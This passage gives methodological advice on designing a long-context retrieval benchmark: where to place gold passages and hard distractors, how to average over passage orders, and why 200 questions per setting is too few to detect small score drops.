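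The builder can put each question's gold passage in a random position, with positions spread evenly across the questions, and keep it there in every condition. The hard distractors should replace random passages whose positions are also spread evenly. If there are only a few passages, it is better to run every item in several orders and average the scores. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) tests both random orders and the order in which a search system ranked the documents. A builder who wants to predict how a search-based product will perform can add the ranked order as a separate condition.

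The test should also have more than the 200 questions per setting used in *The First Drop of Ink*. The step from no hard distractors to one is the most interesting part of the curve, but it may lower the score by only two or three points, which is too small a drop to distinguish reliably from chance variation with 200 questions.
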